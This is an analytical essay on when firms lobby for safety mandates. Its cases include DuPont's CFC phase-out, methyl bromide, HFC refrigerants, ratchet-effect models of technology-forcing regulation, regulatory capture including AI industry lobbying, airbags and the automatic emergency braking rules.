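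The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. answered that DuPont had patented a process for making the leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1980, and had applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty. *Lost in ozone again* (2011) reprints this reply and a letter from an anonymous lawyer who had lobbied for the car-parts trade in 1987. The lawyer recalled that the industry knew about the substitutes and had estimated their cost before the Senate voted on the treaty.

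Both accounts can be largely true. Chemists had known for years which molecules might work, but a company with a patented process still has much to do before it has a safe product and a factory to make it. Days after DuPont's pledge, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* that HFC-134a faced at least five more years of safety tests. DuPont had recently found that another promising compound, a solvent for the electronics industry, was highly toxic to laboratory animals.

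Dugoua tested the question with patents and scientific articles that mention 14 possible substitutes. Their number might have risen after 1987 for reasons unrelated to the treaty, so Dugoua compared them with other industrial chemicals that have no connection to ozone:

effect = (change in patents on substitutes) − (change in patents on comparison chemicals)

By this method, the treaty raised patenting on substitutes by about 400 percent. A second method, which builds a weighted comparison group to match the substitutes' earlier record, gave about 135 percent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Patenting was low and flat before 1987 and then climbed gradually. If firms had been hiding finished inventions, they would have rushed to patent them once the treaty made them valuable, but Dugoua found no such spike.

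However, patents cannot show what DuPont's managers expected. A company may back a rule because it thinks it will outcompete its rivals once the rule is in place, and DuPont had good reason to think so. It spent more than $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, which Falkner calls the largest research effort in the industry.

### How much did self-interest explain?

Most of DuPont's commercial reasons for supporting a CFC phase-out already existed in 1980. CFC prices were flat, and the company had identified substitutes and knew that only regulation could create a market for them. Yet it lobbied against regulation and closed its research program. Its interest in selling substitutes therefore cannot by itself explain why it changed its position in 1986.

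The table compares DuPont's position with public policy at each stage.

| Date | DuPont's position | Public policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Against further limits | EPA proposes limits beyond spray cans |
| September 1986 | For a cap on world emissions | EPA officials say that only an 85 percent cut would stop chlorine building up |
| September 1987 | Supports the treaty, having asked for less | Treaty requires a 50 percent cut by 1998 |
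| March 4, 1988 | Refuses to stop production | Unchanged |
| March 24, 1988 | Pledges a complete phase-out | Unchanged |
| June 1990 | Pledge stands | Treaty requires a phase-out by 2000 |
| October 1991 | Moves its own CFC deadline to 1996 | Unchanged |
| February 1992 | Favors a faster timetable | United States moves its deadline to the end of 1995 |

Until March 1988, DuPont wanted weaker limits on CFCs than regulators did. Afterward it usually wanted stricter ones, and in 1991 its executives urged the EPA to speed up the phase-out. Maxwell and Briscoe's argument is therefore stronger for the complete phase-out than for the original Montreal Protocol.

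The threat of regulation in the United States explains much of the change in 1986. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to regulate CFCs. In May 1986 a federal court approved a settlement that required the agency to decide by a fixed date whether to regulate them. The EPA could still decide not to, but State Department lawyers doubted that such a decision would survive a legal challenge. Colson and Kennedy (1987), in *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions*, cited the agency's earlier statements about the danger. Steed and the head of the industry's Alliance also believed strict domestic rules were coming unless the industry acted first.

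The American aerosol ban had already cut DuPont's sales, while European producers kept theirs. Some officials in the Reagan administration feared this would happen again, and a paper released by the Reagan Library (2024) warned of "potentially serious impact on U.S. industry" if the United States acted alone in 1987. Once regulation looked likely, a treaty that also bound ICI and Atochem was better for DuPont than a law that bound only American firms. That motive is still self-interested, but it is more defensive than a plan to create a new market.

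DuPont attributes its decision to the science. McFarland, who was still with the company, told Congress in *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D* (2007) that DuPont had made its pledge voluntarily, on the basis of the Ozone Trends Panel's report. Another DuPont official testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. The dates partly support this account. Heckert refused the senators on March 4, and the company reversed itself within three weeks. The evidence about ozone changed in that time, while the prospects for substitutes hardly did.

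Falkner objects that the panel's report did not dictate a particular policy. DuPont could have defended the 50 percent cut as a reasonable precaution, as most of the industries that used CFCs did. Falkner thinks DuPont instead chose to get ahead of a trend and influence how the phase-out would work. Maxwell and Briscoe add that DuPont officials knew the findings would bring stricter rules. One vice president argued that a competitor might announce a phase-out first and take the credit. People who don't mention money in a meeting may also have already settled the financial question, and DuPont had turned decisively toward substitutes in 1986.

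Greenpeace takes the harshest view in its case study *Du Pont*, which describes a strategy of denying the problem, delaying regulation, dominating the market for replacements and dumping old products on poorer countries. Good evidence supports the charges of denial and delay. In 1975 DuPont's chairman called the ozone theory "a load of rubbish," and in 1992 the company promised to stop selling CFCs only in the United States and other developed countries. Greenpeace's claim that DuPont had always meant to control the replacement market is less convincing, because a company with that plan would probably not have abandoned its research for five years.

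Public alarm mattered too, mostly because it made regulation more likely. The image of a hole in the sky drew far more attention than a forecast of gradual decline. There is less evidence that consumers directly pushed chemical firms toward substitutes. Dugoua found that patenting of substances consumers never encountered in appliances rose about as much as patenting of substitutes in general.

Most plausibly, scientists, environmental groups and the courts made some regulation likely, and DuPont's commercial position determined how it responded. A company with nothing to sell after a ban might have fought on, as the cotton mills' trade association did over dust. DuPont's pledge instead divided the industry and weakened the argument that a phase-out was impossible. It probably brought the London agreement forward, though it is hard to say by how much. In August 1988 a Senate committee was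 already considering a 95 percent phase-out by 1996, as the Christian Science Monitor reported in *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*.

### What happened when producers had nothing to sell

Gareau compares this case with that of methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying chemical covered by the same treaty. Farmers use it to sterilize soil, mainly for strawberries and tomatoes. In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 metric tons, almost 40 percent of the world total. Scientific advisers to the treaty calculated that eliminating it by 2001 would reduce excess chlorine in the stratosphere by 13 percent, more than any other single measure then available.

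The manufacturers of methyl bromide had no plans to sell an alternative. They sat on the Montreal Protocol's technical committee for the chemical, and many fought to have it conclude that no alternatives existed, but in 1998 the committee identified alternatives for 95 percent of uses. The treaty set a 2005 deadline for industrial countries, but the United States obtained exemptions for almost 10,000 tons that year, after hinting that it might leave the treaty if other members refused. By 2009 the country held more than 90 percent of all exemptions. Gareau concludes that the CFC phase-out succeeded largely because it was the best available outcome for the big producers.

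The contrast supports Maxwell and Briscoe, but the two cases differed in more than their producers. The costs of giving up CFCs were spread over millions of refrigerators and cars, while those of giving up methyl bromide fell on a small, well-organized group of growers in California and Florida, who feared losing sales to foreign farms. The methyl bromide phase-out might have been slow even if its makers had owned a good substitute.

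The phaseout of halons, the ozone-depleting chemicals in fire extinguishers, is also evidence against any claim that a ban needs a producer with a replacement. Industrial countries stopped making halons before they stopped making CFCs, and well before chemical firms had fully commercialized substitutes. Users had large stocks and had been releasing most of the gas in tests and accidents, so they could manage with what they had.

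### What DuPont did not get

The treaty limited harmful chemicals without requiring anyone to buy a particular replacement. It resembled a performance standard in this respect, and DuPont's customers could still buy from other suppliers.

Electronics companies did so first. They cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, a solvent that was the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. American military specifications required such solvents. At first the companies waited for the chemical industry to find a substitute. Then, in 1988, AT&T and a small firm, Petroferm, announced that a cleaner made from natural ingredients would work. Other manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes so the boards needed no cleaning. "We figured we would be better off moving at our own pace," one company's environmental manager told Maxwell and Briscoe. World use of CFC-113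 fell from 276,700 metric tons in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

European makers of spray cans likewise chose hydrocarbons, which cost less than the chemical industry's substitutes. Greenpeace then persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German company to build refrigerators that ran on hydrocarbons. Larger German manufacturers opposed the idea until customers took to it, and by 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90 percent of the German household market. They failed to spread in the United States, largely because of safety regulations. Hydrocarbons are flammable, so the rules had a real purpose, but they also left American refrigerator makers dependent on DuPont and its competitors.

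Congress taxed away much of the windfall on CFCs themselves. The tax it imposed in 1989 started at $1.37 a pound, about twice the price of CFCs, and reached $4.90 in 1996, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance. Maxwell and Briscoe count the tax among DuPont's losses. It did cost DuPont money on CFCs, but wherever it raised the price buyers paid, it also narrowed the price gap between CFCs and DuPont's more expensive substitutes.

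The substitutes were also vulnerable to regulation because they caused environmental harm of their own. DuPont had hoped to meet as much as 40 percent of future demand with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone, though much less than CFCs do. Environmental groups wanted to ban many of them. In January 1990 a DuPont representative urged Congress to be skeptical of claims that other technologies could soon replace CFCs everywhere, and the company warned that even the threat of a ban would discourage investment. Congress set limits anyway and required a phaseout of HCFCs by 2030. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the next choice, contain no chlorine and don't damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

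DuPont and the other big CFC producers still kept most of the refrigeration market, especially in large commercial systems. For a regulator who follows Maxwell and Briscoe's advice, the details of the rule matter as much as the alliance. Governments accepted DuPont's help with the ban, left the choice of replacement mostly open, taxed the windfall, and later restricted the products DuPont had hoped to sell. But Falkner notes that North American and European officials wanted substitutes quickly and largely ignored early warnings that HCFCs and HFCs might need regulation too.

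Maxwell and Briscoe thought climate change would be a much harder problem, because the costs of cutting carbon dioxide would fall heavily on particular industries while the benefits would be spread across the world.

### The same companies and HFCs

The pattern did recur with HFCs, which were one part of the climate problem. In February 2006 DuPont announced that it had found refrigerants for car air conditioners with only about 3 percent of the warming effect of HFC-134a, which the European Union had decided to bar from new car models. Fifteen months later McFarland asked Congress to consider a cap on HFCs, weighted by how much each one warms the climate. McFarland also called for an earlier end to HCFCs, which DuPont had defended in 1990 as necessary. The new position was reasonable because alternatives were by then on sale for nearly every use, and it also suited DuPont, which sold such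 alternatives.

DuPont and Honeywell worked together on a new family of refrigerants, hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs). The 2016 Harvard student essay *DuPont and Honeywell* explains that patents on the older products were expiring and that new ones promised new profits. Honeywell was among the first companies to support the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. Chemours, a DuPont spin-off, also supported it. The partnership had already drawn complaints from competitors and a European antitrust investigation. These firms fit the definition of a sponsor better than DuPont did in 1986, because they already had the replacement when they asked for the limit.

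Both companies also backed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020, which reduces American production and imports of HFCs in steps. Its limit is 60 percent of the baseline for 2024 through 2028 and falls to 15 percent in 2036. But HFOs also pose an environmental problem, because the main HFO used in cars breaks down in the air into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water. In 2023 five European countries proposed restrictions on long-lasting fluorinated chemicals that would cover several HFOs. A ban on those HFOs would favor hydrocarbons, carbon dioxide and ammonia, old refrigerants that no company controls by patent.

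## The view that firms with safer technology seldom ask for mandates

According to the third view of safety mandates, firms mostly try to weaken or prevent safety rules, and a firm with safer technology usually joins the opposition or keeps quiet. DuPont, for example, fought limits on CFCs for more than a decade before it supported any. If this view is right, weak or missing rules are a greater risk to the public than rules that protect the firm that lobbied for them.

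The Harvard scholars Moss and Carpenter take this position in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to a 2014 book on regulatory capture. They think industry pressure to shrink regulation is "probably now considerably more common" than industry efforts to expand it. Regulators that oversee a single industry, as the old airline and trucking regulators did, have become rarer, while health, safety and environmental rules have multiplied. Richard Posner, a judge and contributor to the book, thinks regulation has changed so much that the word "capture" no longer means anything useful. These are experts' judgments rather than counts of cases, but economists have found a reason to expect firms to hold back from asking for mandates.

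### The ratchet effect

In technology-forcing regulation, regulators demand more than any firm can yet do cheaply and expect firms to invent a way to comply. Its weakness is that the regulator can revise the standard after seeing what firms have achieved. The ratchet effect arises because a firm that finds a cheap way to comply may then face a stricter standard, while an industry that finds nothing may get a looser one.

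*Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao 1988) applied the idea to American car makers. In Puller's summary of the model, the industry decides as a single body how much to invest, and the regulator doesn't know how much the industry could achieve. The industry invests too little because poor results make the task look hard to the regulator. Puller also cites analysts who believe that car makers' foot-dragging delayed federal emission standards for several years in the 1970s.

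Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, explains why a government might relax a standard instead of enforcing it. Congress sets the standard years ahead so that firms have time to redesign their products. If they haven't redesigned them by the deadline, they can comply only in expensive ways, such as selling fewer of their large cars. Enforcement would then cost society so much that the government may prefer to relent. In 1984 and 1985 car makers asked for relief from fuel-economy standards, and the government granted it as the model years began.

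Suppose a firm thinks the government will relent with probability p. In Kleit's model, early improvements of size F cost aF², and last-minute improvements of size H cost bH², where b is larger than a. In the model's final round, the firm makes only a fraction k of the early improvement that would be best for society:

k = (a + b)(1 − p) / (a + b(1 − p))

If b is twice a, a firm that expects a 50 percent chance of relief makes 75 percent of the desired improvement. At a 90 percent chance it makes 25 percent, and if it is certain of relief it makes none.

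Yet car makers did eventually install pollution controls, after loud complaints and some delay. Kleit suggests that they could not be sure a president could overrule the agency in charge, which had to answer to the congressional committee behind the standard. The ratchet effect may therefore have slowed the standards without defeating them. Some of the delay may also have occurred because the standards were hard to meet. Outsiders struggle to tell whether a firm is unable or unwilling to improve, and this uncertainty gives the firm its bargaining power.

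### What changes when the firm has a rival

A model that treats the industry as one decision-maker leaves out the chance to raise rivals' costs. Puller put it back in, with a game in four stages:

1. The regulator sets a performance standard for every firm, such as a 10 percent cut in emissions per gallon of gasoline.
2. Each firm chooses how much to spend on research that would make compliance cheaper.
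3. The regulator looks at the results and revises the standard, up or down, to maximize public welfare.
4. The firms comply and compete for customers.

In the worked example, a firm's cost per unit is c = ax + λx² − φxI, where x is the strictness of the standard (from 0 to 1), I is the firm's innovation, and a, λ and φ are positive constants. Innovation makes each increase in strictness cheaper, so a regulator who weighs costs against pollution will raise x in response. Puller compared this regulator with one who can promise never to revise the original standard.

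| | Strictness | Innovation per firm | Share of the possible gain in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, fixed standard | 0.90 | 0.12 | 98% |
| One firm, revisable standard | 0.77 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Two firms, fixed standard | 0.98 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms, revisable standard | 0.97 | 0.08 | 99% |

A monopolist that faces a revisable standard does no research. In the example, it earns a profit of about 0.173, compared with 0.162 under the fixed standard. It gives up cheaper compliance, but it saves the cost of research and gets a looser rule.

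When there are two firms and one does no research, the other can innovate and prompt the regulator to set a stricter standard that only the innovator can meet cheaply. Both firms innovate to avoid this risk, so the regulator achieves almost as much as it would have with a fixed standard.

Even so, each firm innovates slightly less than under a fixed standard (0.08 rather than 0.10), so competition between equal firms weakens the ratchet effect but doesn't reverse it. As in the first section's two-firm example, a stricter standard that costs both firms the same hurts both.

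### When a firm gains by showing what it can do

For the effect to reverse, one firm needs a substantial safety advantage. Puller held the leader's constant a at 0.25 and raised its rival's from 0.25 to 0.90, which makes compliance steadily more expensive for the rival. The leader's incentive did not rise steadily with the gap:

- **With a modest gap**, the regulator eases the standard to keep the rival competitive, so the leader gains almost nothing from more research.
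- **With the rival's constant between 0.6 and 0.8**, the leader innovates heavily, the regulator sets a very strict standard, and the rival leaves the market. Consumers gain and pollution falls.
- **With a still larger gap**, the regulator decides not to regulate. Both firms earn high profits and pollution stays high.

Real regulators also worry about creating a monopoly. In 1998 the Department of Energy thought that requiring every refrigerator to be as efficient as the more efficient manufacturer's could raise antitrust concerns.

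The leader must also be able to keep its technology to itself. In the example, each firm's innovation is 0.08 when none of the technology spills over to the rival, 0.04 when 40 percent does, and zero when 80 percent does. Strong patents or trade secrets therefore make it more likely that a firm will sponsor a mandate.

A sponsor with more rivals needs a smaller cost advantage to profit from a mandate, although it also faces more opponents. Puller solved the example only for one and two firms, but the earlier arithmetic extends to more. With n firms in the market, a mandate raises the sponsor's profit if it raises each rival's cost by more than n/(n − 1) times the sponsor's own increase. That ratio is 2 with two firms, 1.5 with three and 1.25 with five.

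Whirlpool's campaign for stricter refrigerator rules fits the model well. Doug Horstmann, a vice-president of Maytag, complained that Whirlpool believed "government regulations can be used to their competitive advantage." Chrysler is a weaker example, because it gained its advantage in fuel economy by dropping large cars rather than by innovating. The standard it wanted to raise stayed at 27.5 miles per gallon, and manufacturers appear to have used new fuel-saving technology to make cars more powerful rather than more economical. The ratchet effect could explain that choice, but so could demand for faster cars.

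In Puller's model, firms influence the standard only through what they invent. Nobody lobbies, and everyone knows everyone else's costs. The model therefore explains when a firm would want to reveal a safety improvement, which is only part of what it takes to become the sponsor of a mandate. Puller also declined to generalize from the example because the results depend heavily on the chosen formulas and numbers.

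### Do firms that reveal low costs get stricter standards?

The ratchet effect depends on regulators tightening standards for firms that do well. In *The informational value of environmental taxes*, Ambec and Coria (2021) tested this with Swedish rules on nitrogen oxides, which acidify lakes and forests. Local authorities set a separate emission limit for each industrial boiler. In 1992 Sweden added a national tax of 40 kronor per kilogram on emissions from larger boilers.

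The tax gives a firm a reason to cut emissions as long as removing another kilogram costs less than the tax on it. If the boiler's emissions fall well below the legal limit, the authorities learn that the firm can reduce them cheaply. A firm that foresees this might pollute more than it needs to, and pay the extra tax, to avoid a tighter limit later.

Ambec and Coria compared 516 taxed boilers with 223 that faced only the standards, using records from 1980 to 2012. Authorities had revised 60 percent of the standards for taxed boilers and 41 percent of those for untaxed ones. The first revision was about 40 percent stricter for taxed boilers, but across all revisions strictness was about the same for both groups. Ambec and Coria suggest that authorities may later have asked operators of untaxed boilers to adopt the methods that had worked at taxed ones.

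Authorities also revised limits more often for taxed boilers that had stayed well below them. Those revisions were almost 24 percent stricter among boilers already running when the tax began, but the full sample of taxed boilers showed no clear pattern. Weak evidence suggests that authorities were more lenient with the older boilers whose owners had installed control equipment, perhaps to reward the investment.

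The Swedish evidence supports the first half of the argument, that good performance can bring a stricter standard, though the penalty was uneven. It doesn't show that firms hid what they could do. The firms also lacked the opposing incentive to reveal low costs, because each boiler had its own limit and a firm could not directly impose a stricter standard on its competitors the way Whirlpool hoped to.

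### Political reasons for silence

A firm that would profit from a mandate may still decide not to ask for one. Trade associations can agree far more easily on less regulation, which lowers costs for most members, than on a rule that would hurt some of them. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in the introduction to *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, give this as a reason to expect more pressure for deregulation than for barriers to entry. A firm that lobbies for a mandate its allies oppose also risks losing their support on every other issue.

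Joint research can have a similar effect. In 1989 the major car makers and oil refiners set up a shared program on cleaner gasoline. Puller warns that such a venture could suppress innovation if members did all their research through it, because none of them could then get ahead of the others. The refiners Unocal and ARCO kept their own programs, and Unocal later profited from the patents its program produced.

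Fear of liability also deters firms from asking for mandates. A firm that asks for one has to argue that products without the technology are dangerous, and it may have sold many such products itself. Injured customers could use that argument in court. The new technology can also lead to legal claims, as the antifreeze makers feared. Outsiders can't easily establish how often such fears keep a firm quiet, because companies rarely publish their lawyers' advice.

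A parts supplier may also avoid asking for a mandate for fear of angering its customers, and a firm whose buyers pay extra for safety may prefer to be the only one that offers it. But buyers have less reason to pay when the harm falls on other people. In 1970 Phil Myers, president of a society of automotive engineers, wrote that individual buyers would not choose to spend more on cleaner cars, and that government therefore had to shape the market. Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* describes Myers as presenting himself as a spokesman for industry while supporting the Clean Air Act. Firms should therefore be more likely to sponsor rules against pollution than rules requiring features that protect the buyer.

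### Capture that removes rules

Stigler's theory was about firms that acquire regulation to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture. They distinguish it from corrosive capture, in which firms make a rule weaker than the public interest requires or get officials to enforce it less. Their possible examples include decisions by two federal banking agencies in the 1990s and early 2000s to exempt nationally chartered lenders from state mortgage laws.

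The right remedy depends on how firms have captured a rule. Let B be the rule's benefit to the public, K its cost, and C the loss caused by special-interest influence. In simplified form, Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if B − K − C is positive, because the rule is still worth having, and strong if it is negative. When capture is strong, repeal is a sensible response to a rule that mainly keeps out competitors. But if firms have weakened the rule, repeal would weaken regulation further, and it may be better to replace the rule with a tougher one.

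Carpenter and Moss also argue that anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry intended the change and acted to bring it about. They criticize Bartel and Thomas, among others, for inferring too much from statistical associations. Few claims about corrosive capture would meet their standard of proof either.

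Interviews with specialists suggest that the concern extends to AI. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews about industry influence on American policy, held in January and February 2024. Six were with American civil-society groups, five with academics and other researchers, four with think tanks in Europe and Britain, and two with a current and a former congressional staffer. In most of the interviews, experts worried that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none, rather than excessive rules that protect established companies. Their examples included attempts to weaken the European Union's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and narrowing its definition of advanced ones.

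The researchers also counted how many interviews identified each channel of influence:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the policy agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' deference to high-status companies | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These figures reflect what the experts noticed, not how much each channel changed policy. The sample was small, and Wei and colleagues chose it partly for convenience, through lists, searches and referrals. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They also showed the experts a table of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. The interviews are now almost three years old. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had already been captured.

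More recent work is consistent with this view. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, identified 249 instances of what they classed as capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. The most common accompanying arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires lighter regulation. The study describes tactics and does not measure how much capture occurs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, also says that in recent decades the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats", meaning rules that keep competitors out.

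A company can also gain an advantage from a rule by weakening it. One expert told Wei and colleagues that a company might seek an exemption for itself, which would weaken the rule and leave its competitors to bear the cost.

### Why a few exceptions may matter more than the average

Even if few firms sponsor mandates, they could have a large effect, because a mandate binds the whole market. A pledge by one company, DuPont, divided its industry. Regulators also depend on firms to tell them what is feasible, which is how Unocal alone could influence a gasoline standard for all of California.

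Once a firm has asked for a mandate, officials learn little from knowing that most firms stay silent. This firm has decided that its likely gain outweighs the ratchet effect, the anger of its trade association and the risk of lawsuits. Its advantage is therefore probably larger than usual, which makes a strict rule more likely to drive out its rivals. The general tendency to stay silent matters more to a government that has not heard from any firm. If most firms with safer technology keep quiet, a government that waits for one to ask will miss many of the rules it needs.

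## Can parts suppliers win a mandate against the firms they supply?

A parts supplier seems the most likely firm to ask for a mandate. It doesn't have to comply with the rule, so it has no reason to hide what its technology can do to get a looser standard. But, like a scrubber maker, it would be forcing its own customers to buy its technology, and they often buy other things from it too.

The supplier's gain depends on how many cars would otherwise go without the part:

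yearly gain = profit per part × supplier's share of sales × cars that would otherwise lack the part

Suppose carmakers build 10 million cars a year, and a supplier with a quarter of the market earns $20 on each part. If only 10 percent of cars already have the part, a mandate adds 9 million sales a year across the market and is worth $45 million a year to the supplier. If 90 percent already have it, the mandate is worth only $5 million. The supplier also earns $200 million a year on other parts, and expects to lose 5 percent of that, or $10 million, if it angers carmakers by campaigning for the mandate. Campaigning would be profitable when few cars have the part, but not when most do. A specialist that sells carmakers only this part would risk less by campaigning.

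A mandate doesn't guarantee a supplier sales, because a carmaker may buy from a competitor, build the part itself, or comply with a different device.

### How Eaton and Ford developed the airbag

Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags* traces the airbag to John Hetrick, a Pennsylvania technician who patented an inflatable "safety cushion" in 1953. Hetrick's wife wrote to all the car companies in Detroit, but none took up the idea, and he never earned anything from the patent.

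Eaton, Yale and Towne, an industrial supplier now called Eaton, began work on airbags in 1964 because it wanted new products to sell. It hired David Hass, an engineer who had written a thesis on the idea at Chrysler's engineering institute, to lead a multimillion-dollar study. Ford soon joined, set the design requirements and ran the crash tests. In the first 42 tests, the bags reduced the deceleration of dummies' heads and chests by 40 to 50 percent. In 1968 the two companies concluded that airbags were feasible, and they planned to offer them on large Ford and Mercury cars for 1971.

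Eaton also met federal safety officials in 1968. The meeting may have encouraged them, but Ford's enthusiasm mattered too. In July 1969 the government warned carmakers that it intended to require passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. It set a target date of January 1, 1972. Federal Highway Administrator Francis Turner was responding to Ford's early optimism when he called airbags "an optimum solution in the final stages of development."

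Airbags were not in the final stages of development. In late 1969, Ford's chief body engineer reported "serious performance deficiencies" in the equipment meant for production. Child-size dummies whose faces were too close to the bag had suffered the equivalent of fatal injuries, and the bags worked poorly in angled crashes. Carmakers unanimously told the government that its deadline was impossible to meet.

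Eaton had spent years on a product that might not sell without a rule requiring it, and Ford, the customer that had helped develop it, was fighting the rule. In 1970 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, then a Ford executive, asked President Nixon for relief from regulations that were "ruining the car business."

### Fifteen years of reversals

General Motors went further with airbags than any other carmaker in the 1970s. It prepared to build 100,000 airbag-equipped cars a year and offered airbags on large models from 1974 to 1976, but built only 10,321 cars with them. The *Wall Street Journal* accused GM and its dealers of discouraging sales, a charge that *Invention & Technology* calls bizarre, given how much the company had invested. GM's own divisions made the major components, so even strong sales would have brought outside suppliers little business.

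The government changed its position several times. It postponed the original deadline, and for a time it accepted seat belts that kept the car from starting until the occupants buckled them. Drivers hated the device, and in 1974 Congress barred the government from requiring it. The Carter administration ordered passive restraints again in 1977, starting with 1982 models, and the Reagan administration rescinded the order in 1981.

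Eaton had already left the business in 1978, according to Invention & Technology, because the market looked too small and it feared lawsuits over injuries. The government had reinstated the requirement only a year earlier, which suggests that Eaton didn't trust it to last. A supplier has to invest years before it makes any sales, so a mandate that the next administration can cancel is worth much less to it than one that looks permanent.

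State Farm and other insurers challenged the 1981 decision in court. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not justified abandoning the requirement, partly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. The government issued a new rule in 1984 that would phase in passive restraints from the 1987 model year.

The new rule still didn't guarantee airbag sales, because carmakers could comply with automatic seat belts, which the closing door or a motor pulled into place. Many buyers found these belts awkward. Chrysler, now run by Iacocca, made driver airbags standard in all the cars it built and advertised them on television. Its competitors hurried to replace their automatic belts. In 1991 Congress required airbags by name, for the front seats of all new cars and light trucks by 1998. According to Invention & Technology, Congress was ratifying "what was already happening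 in the marketplace."

### Who won the airbag mandate?

Suppliers did much to make airbags practical. In 1969 the engineer Allen Breed developed a reliable crash sensor that cost five dollars. The chemical company Thiokol, later part of Morton, began testing solid propellants in 1968 to replace the bulky tanks of compressed gas in earlier designs. Both companies eventually profited. In 1994 Breed's firm earned an estimated $66 million, and Morton, which also sold salt and other chemicals, earned $269 million.

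The political pressure came mainly from groups other than the parts suppliers. Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* called for passive protection and helped bring about the 1966 law that let the government set car-safety standards. Insurers and public-interest groups sued officials whenever the requirement was delayed. Insurers had a financial interest because they pay for injuries, but unlike parts suppliers, they could sue without losing carmakers as customers. The Supreme Court then prevented the government from dropping the rule without a better explanation.

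Invention & Technology also credits two car executives, GM's president Edward Cole for supporting the early work and Iacocca for winning over buyers. It describes no lobbying by suppliers. An engineering history could have missed private lobbying, but Eaton's withdrawal makes it unlikely that Eaton, at least, was driving the campaign by the late 1970s.

### Tests that left out children

The government had treated the airbag as a substitute for the seat belt, so its standard required cars to protect an unbelted, average-sized male dummy in a 30-mph crash into a barrier. A bag has to inflate quickly and forcefully to catch an unbelted man, and that force can kill a child or a small adult sitting close to it.

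From 1990 to 2000, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration identified 175 deaths caused by airbags, 104 of them children. It estimated that airbags had saved more than 6,000 lives over the same period, so the mandate was still worth having. But some of the deaths were avoidable. Ford had seen the danger to children in 1969. GM investigated crashes involving its 1970s cars and found that the passenger bag reduced severe injuries by about 16 percent but made lesser injuries about 34 percent more likely, often because it struck someone sitting out of position.

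The test was only partly to blame. GM's 1974 system used a second charge to inflate the passenger bag faster in severe crashes, so carmakers could in principle have made bags that inflated more gently in mild ones. But they earned no credit for this under the standard, because the test didn't measure the risk to children. In 1997 NHTSA changed the test to allow less powerful bags, and in 2000 it added dummies representing children and small women.

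Waiting for a perfect airbag would also have led to deaths. A better rule would have required tests for the harms engineers already knew about, and regulators would have updated it as evidence came in from cars on the road.

### What parts makers asked for in 2015

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses cameras, radar or other sensors to detect an imminent collision, and brakes if the driver doesn't. The suppliers' trade association, MEMA, represented more than 1,000 companies in 2015. It said suppliers made more than two-thirds of the value of a car.

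Ann Wilson told a House subcommittee on behalf of MEMA that AEB and related driver aids were a large missed opportunity (*Testimony of Ann Wilson*, 2015). A study for the association had estimated that these aids could prevent 30 percent of crashes and save 10,000 lives a year, but their market share was growing by only 2 to 5 percent a year.

Wilson had good evidence that a mandate would help. The government had required all new vehicles to have rearview cameras by 2018, and 56 percent already had them. The cameras' average price had fallen from $722 in 2010 to $550. Surround-view cameras, which no rule required, were in about 1 percent of new vehicles, and MEMA expected them to reach only 3 percent by 2020.

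Yet Wilson didn't ask Congress to mandate AEB. MEMA wanted the government's new-car ratings to cover more of the technology, window labels to list it, and carmakers that installed it to receive credits toward their greenhouse-gas targets. Credits and ratings would have sold more parts while giving carmakers something in return. MEMA may have preferred them for other reasons, but they fit the interests of a supplier that wants more orders without antagonizing its customers.

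Then in 2016, without a mandate, 20 carmakers promised to make basic AEB standard on nearly all their vehicles. NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that auto insurers fund, brokered the agreement. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 have now kept the promise, including for heavier pickups and vans. The promise was easy to meet because a car qualified if it could slow by 10 mph in either of two tests, one at 12 mph and one at 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both.

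### Suppliers split over the 2024 rule

In November 2021 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to require automatic emergency braking. The resulting rule, FMVSS 127, applies to nearly all new cars and light trucks from September 1, 2029. In track tests, a vehicle must avoid touching a test vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and must avoid pedestrian dummies in daylight and darkness. Outside the tests, the system must also operate at up to 90 mph when a crash with another vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* estimates that the rule will save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year.

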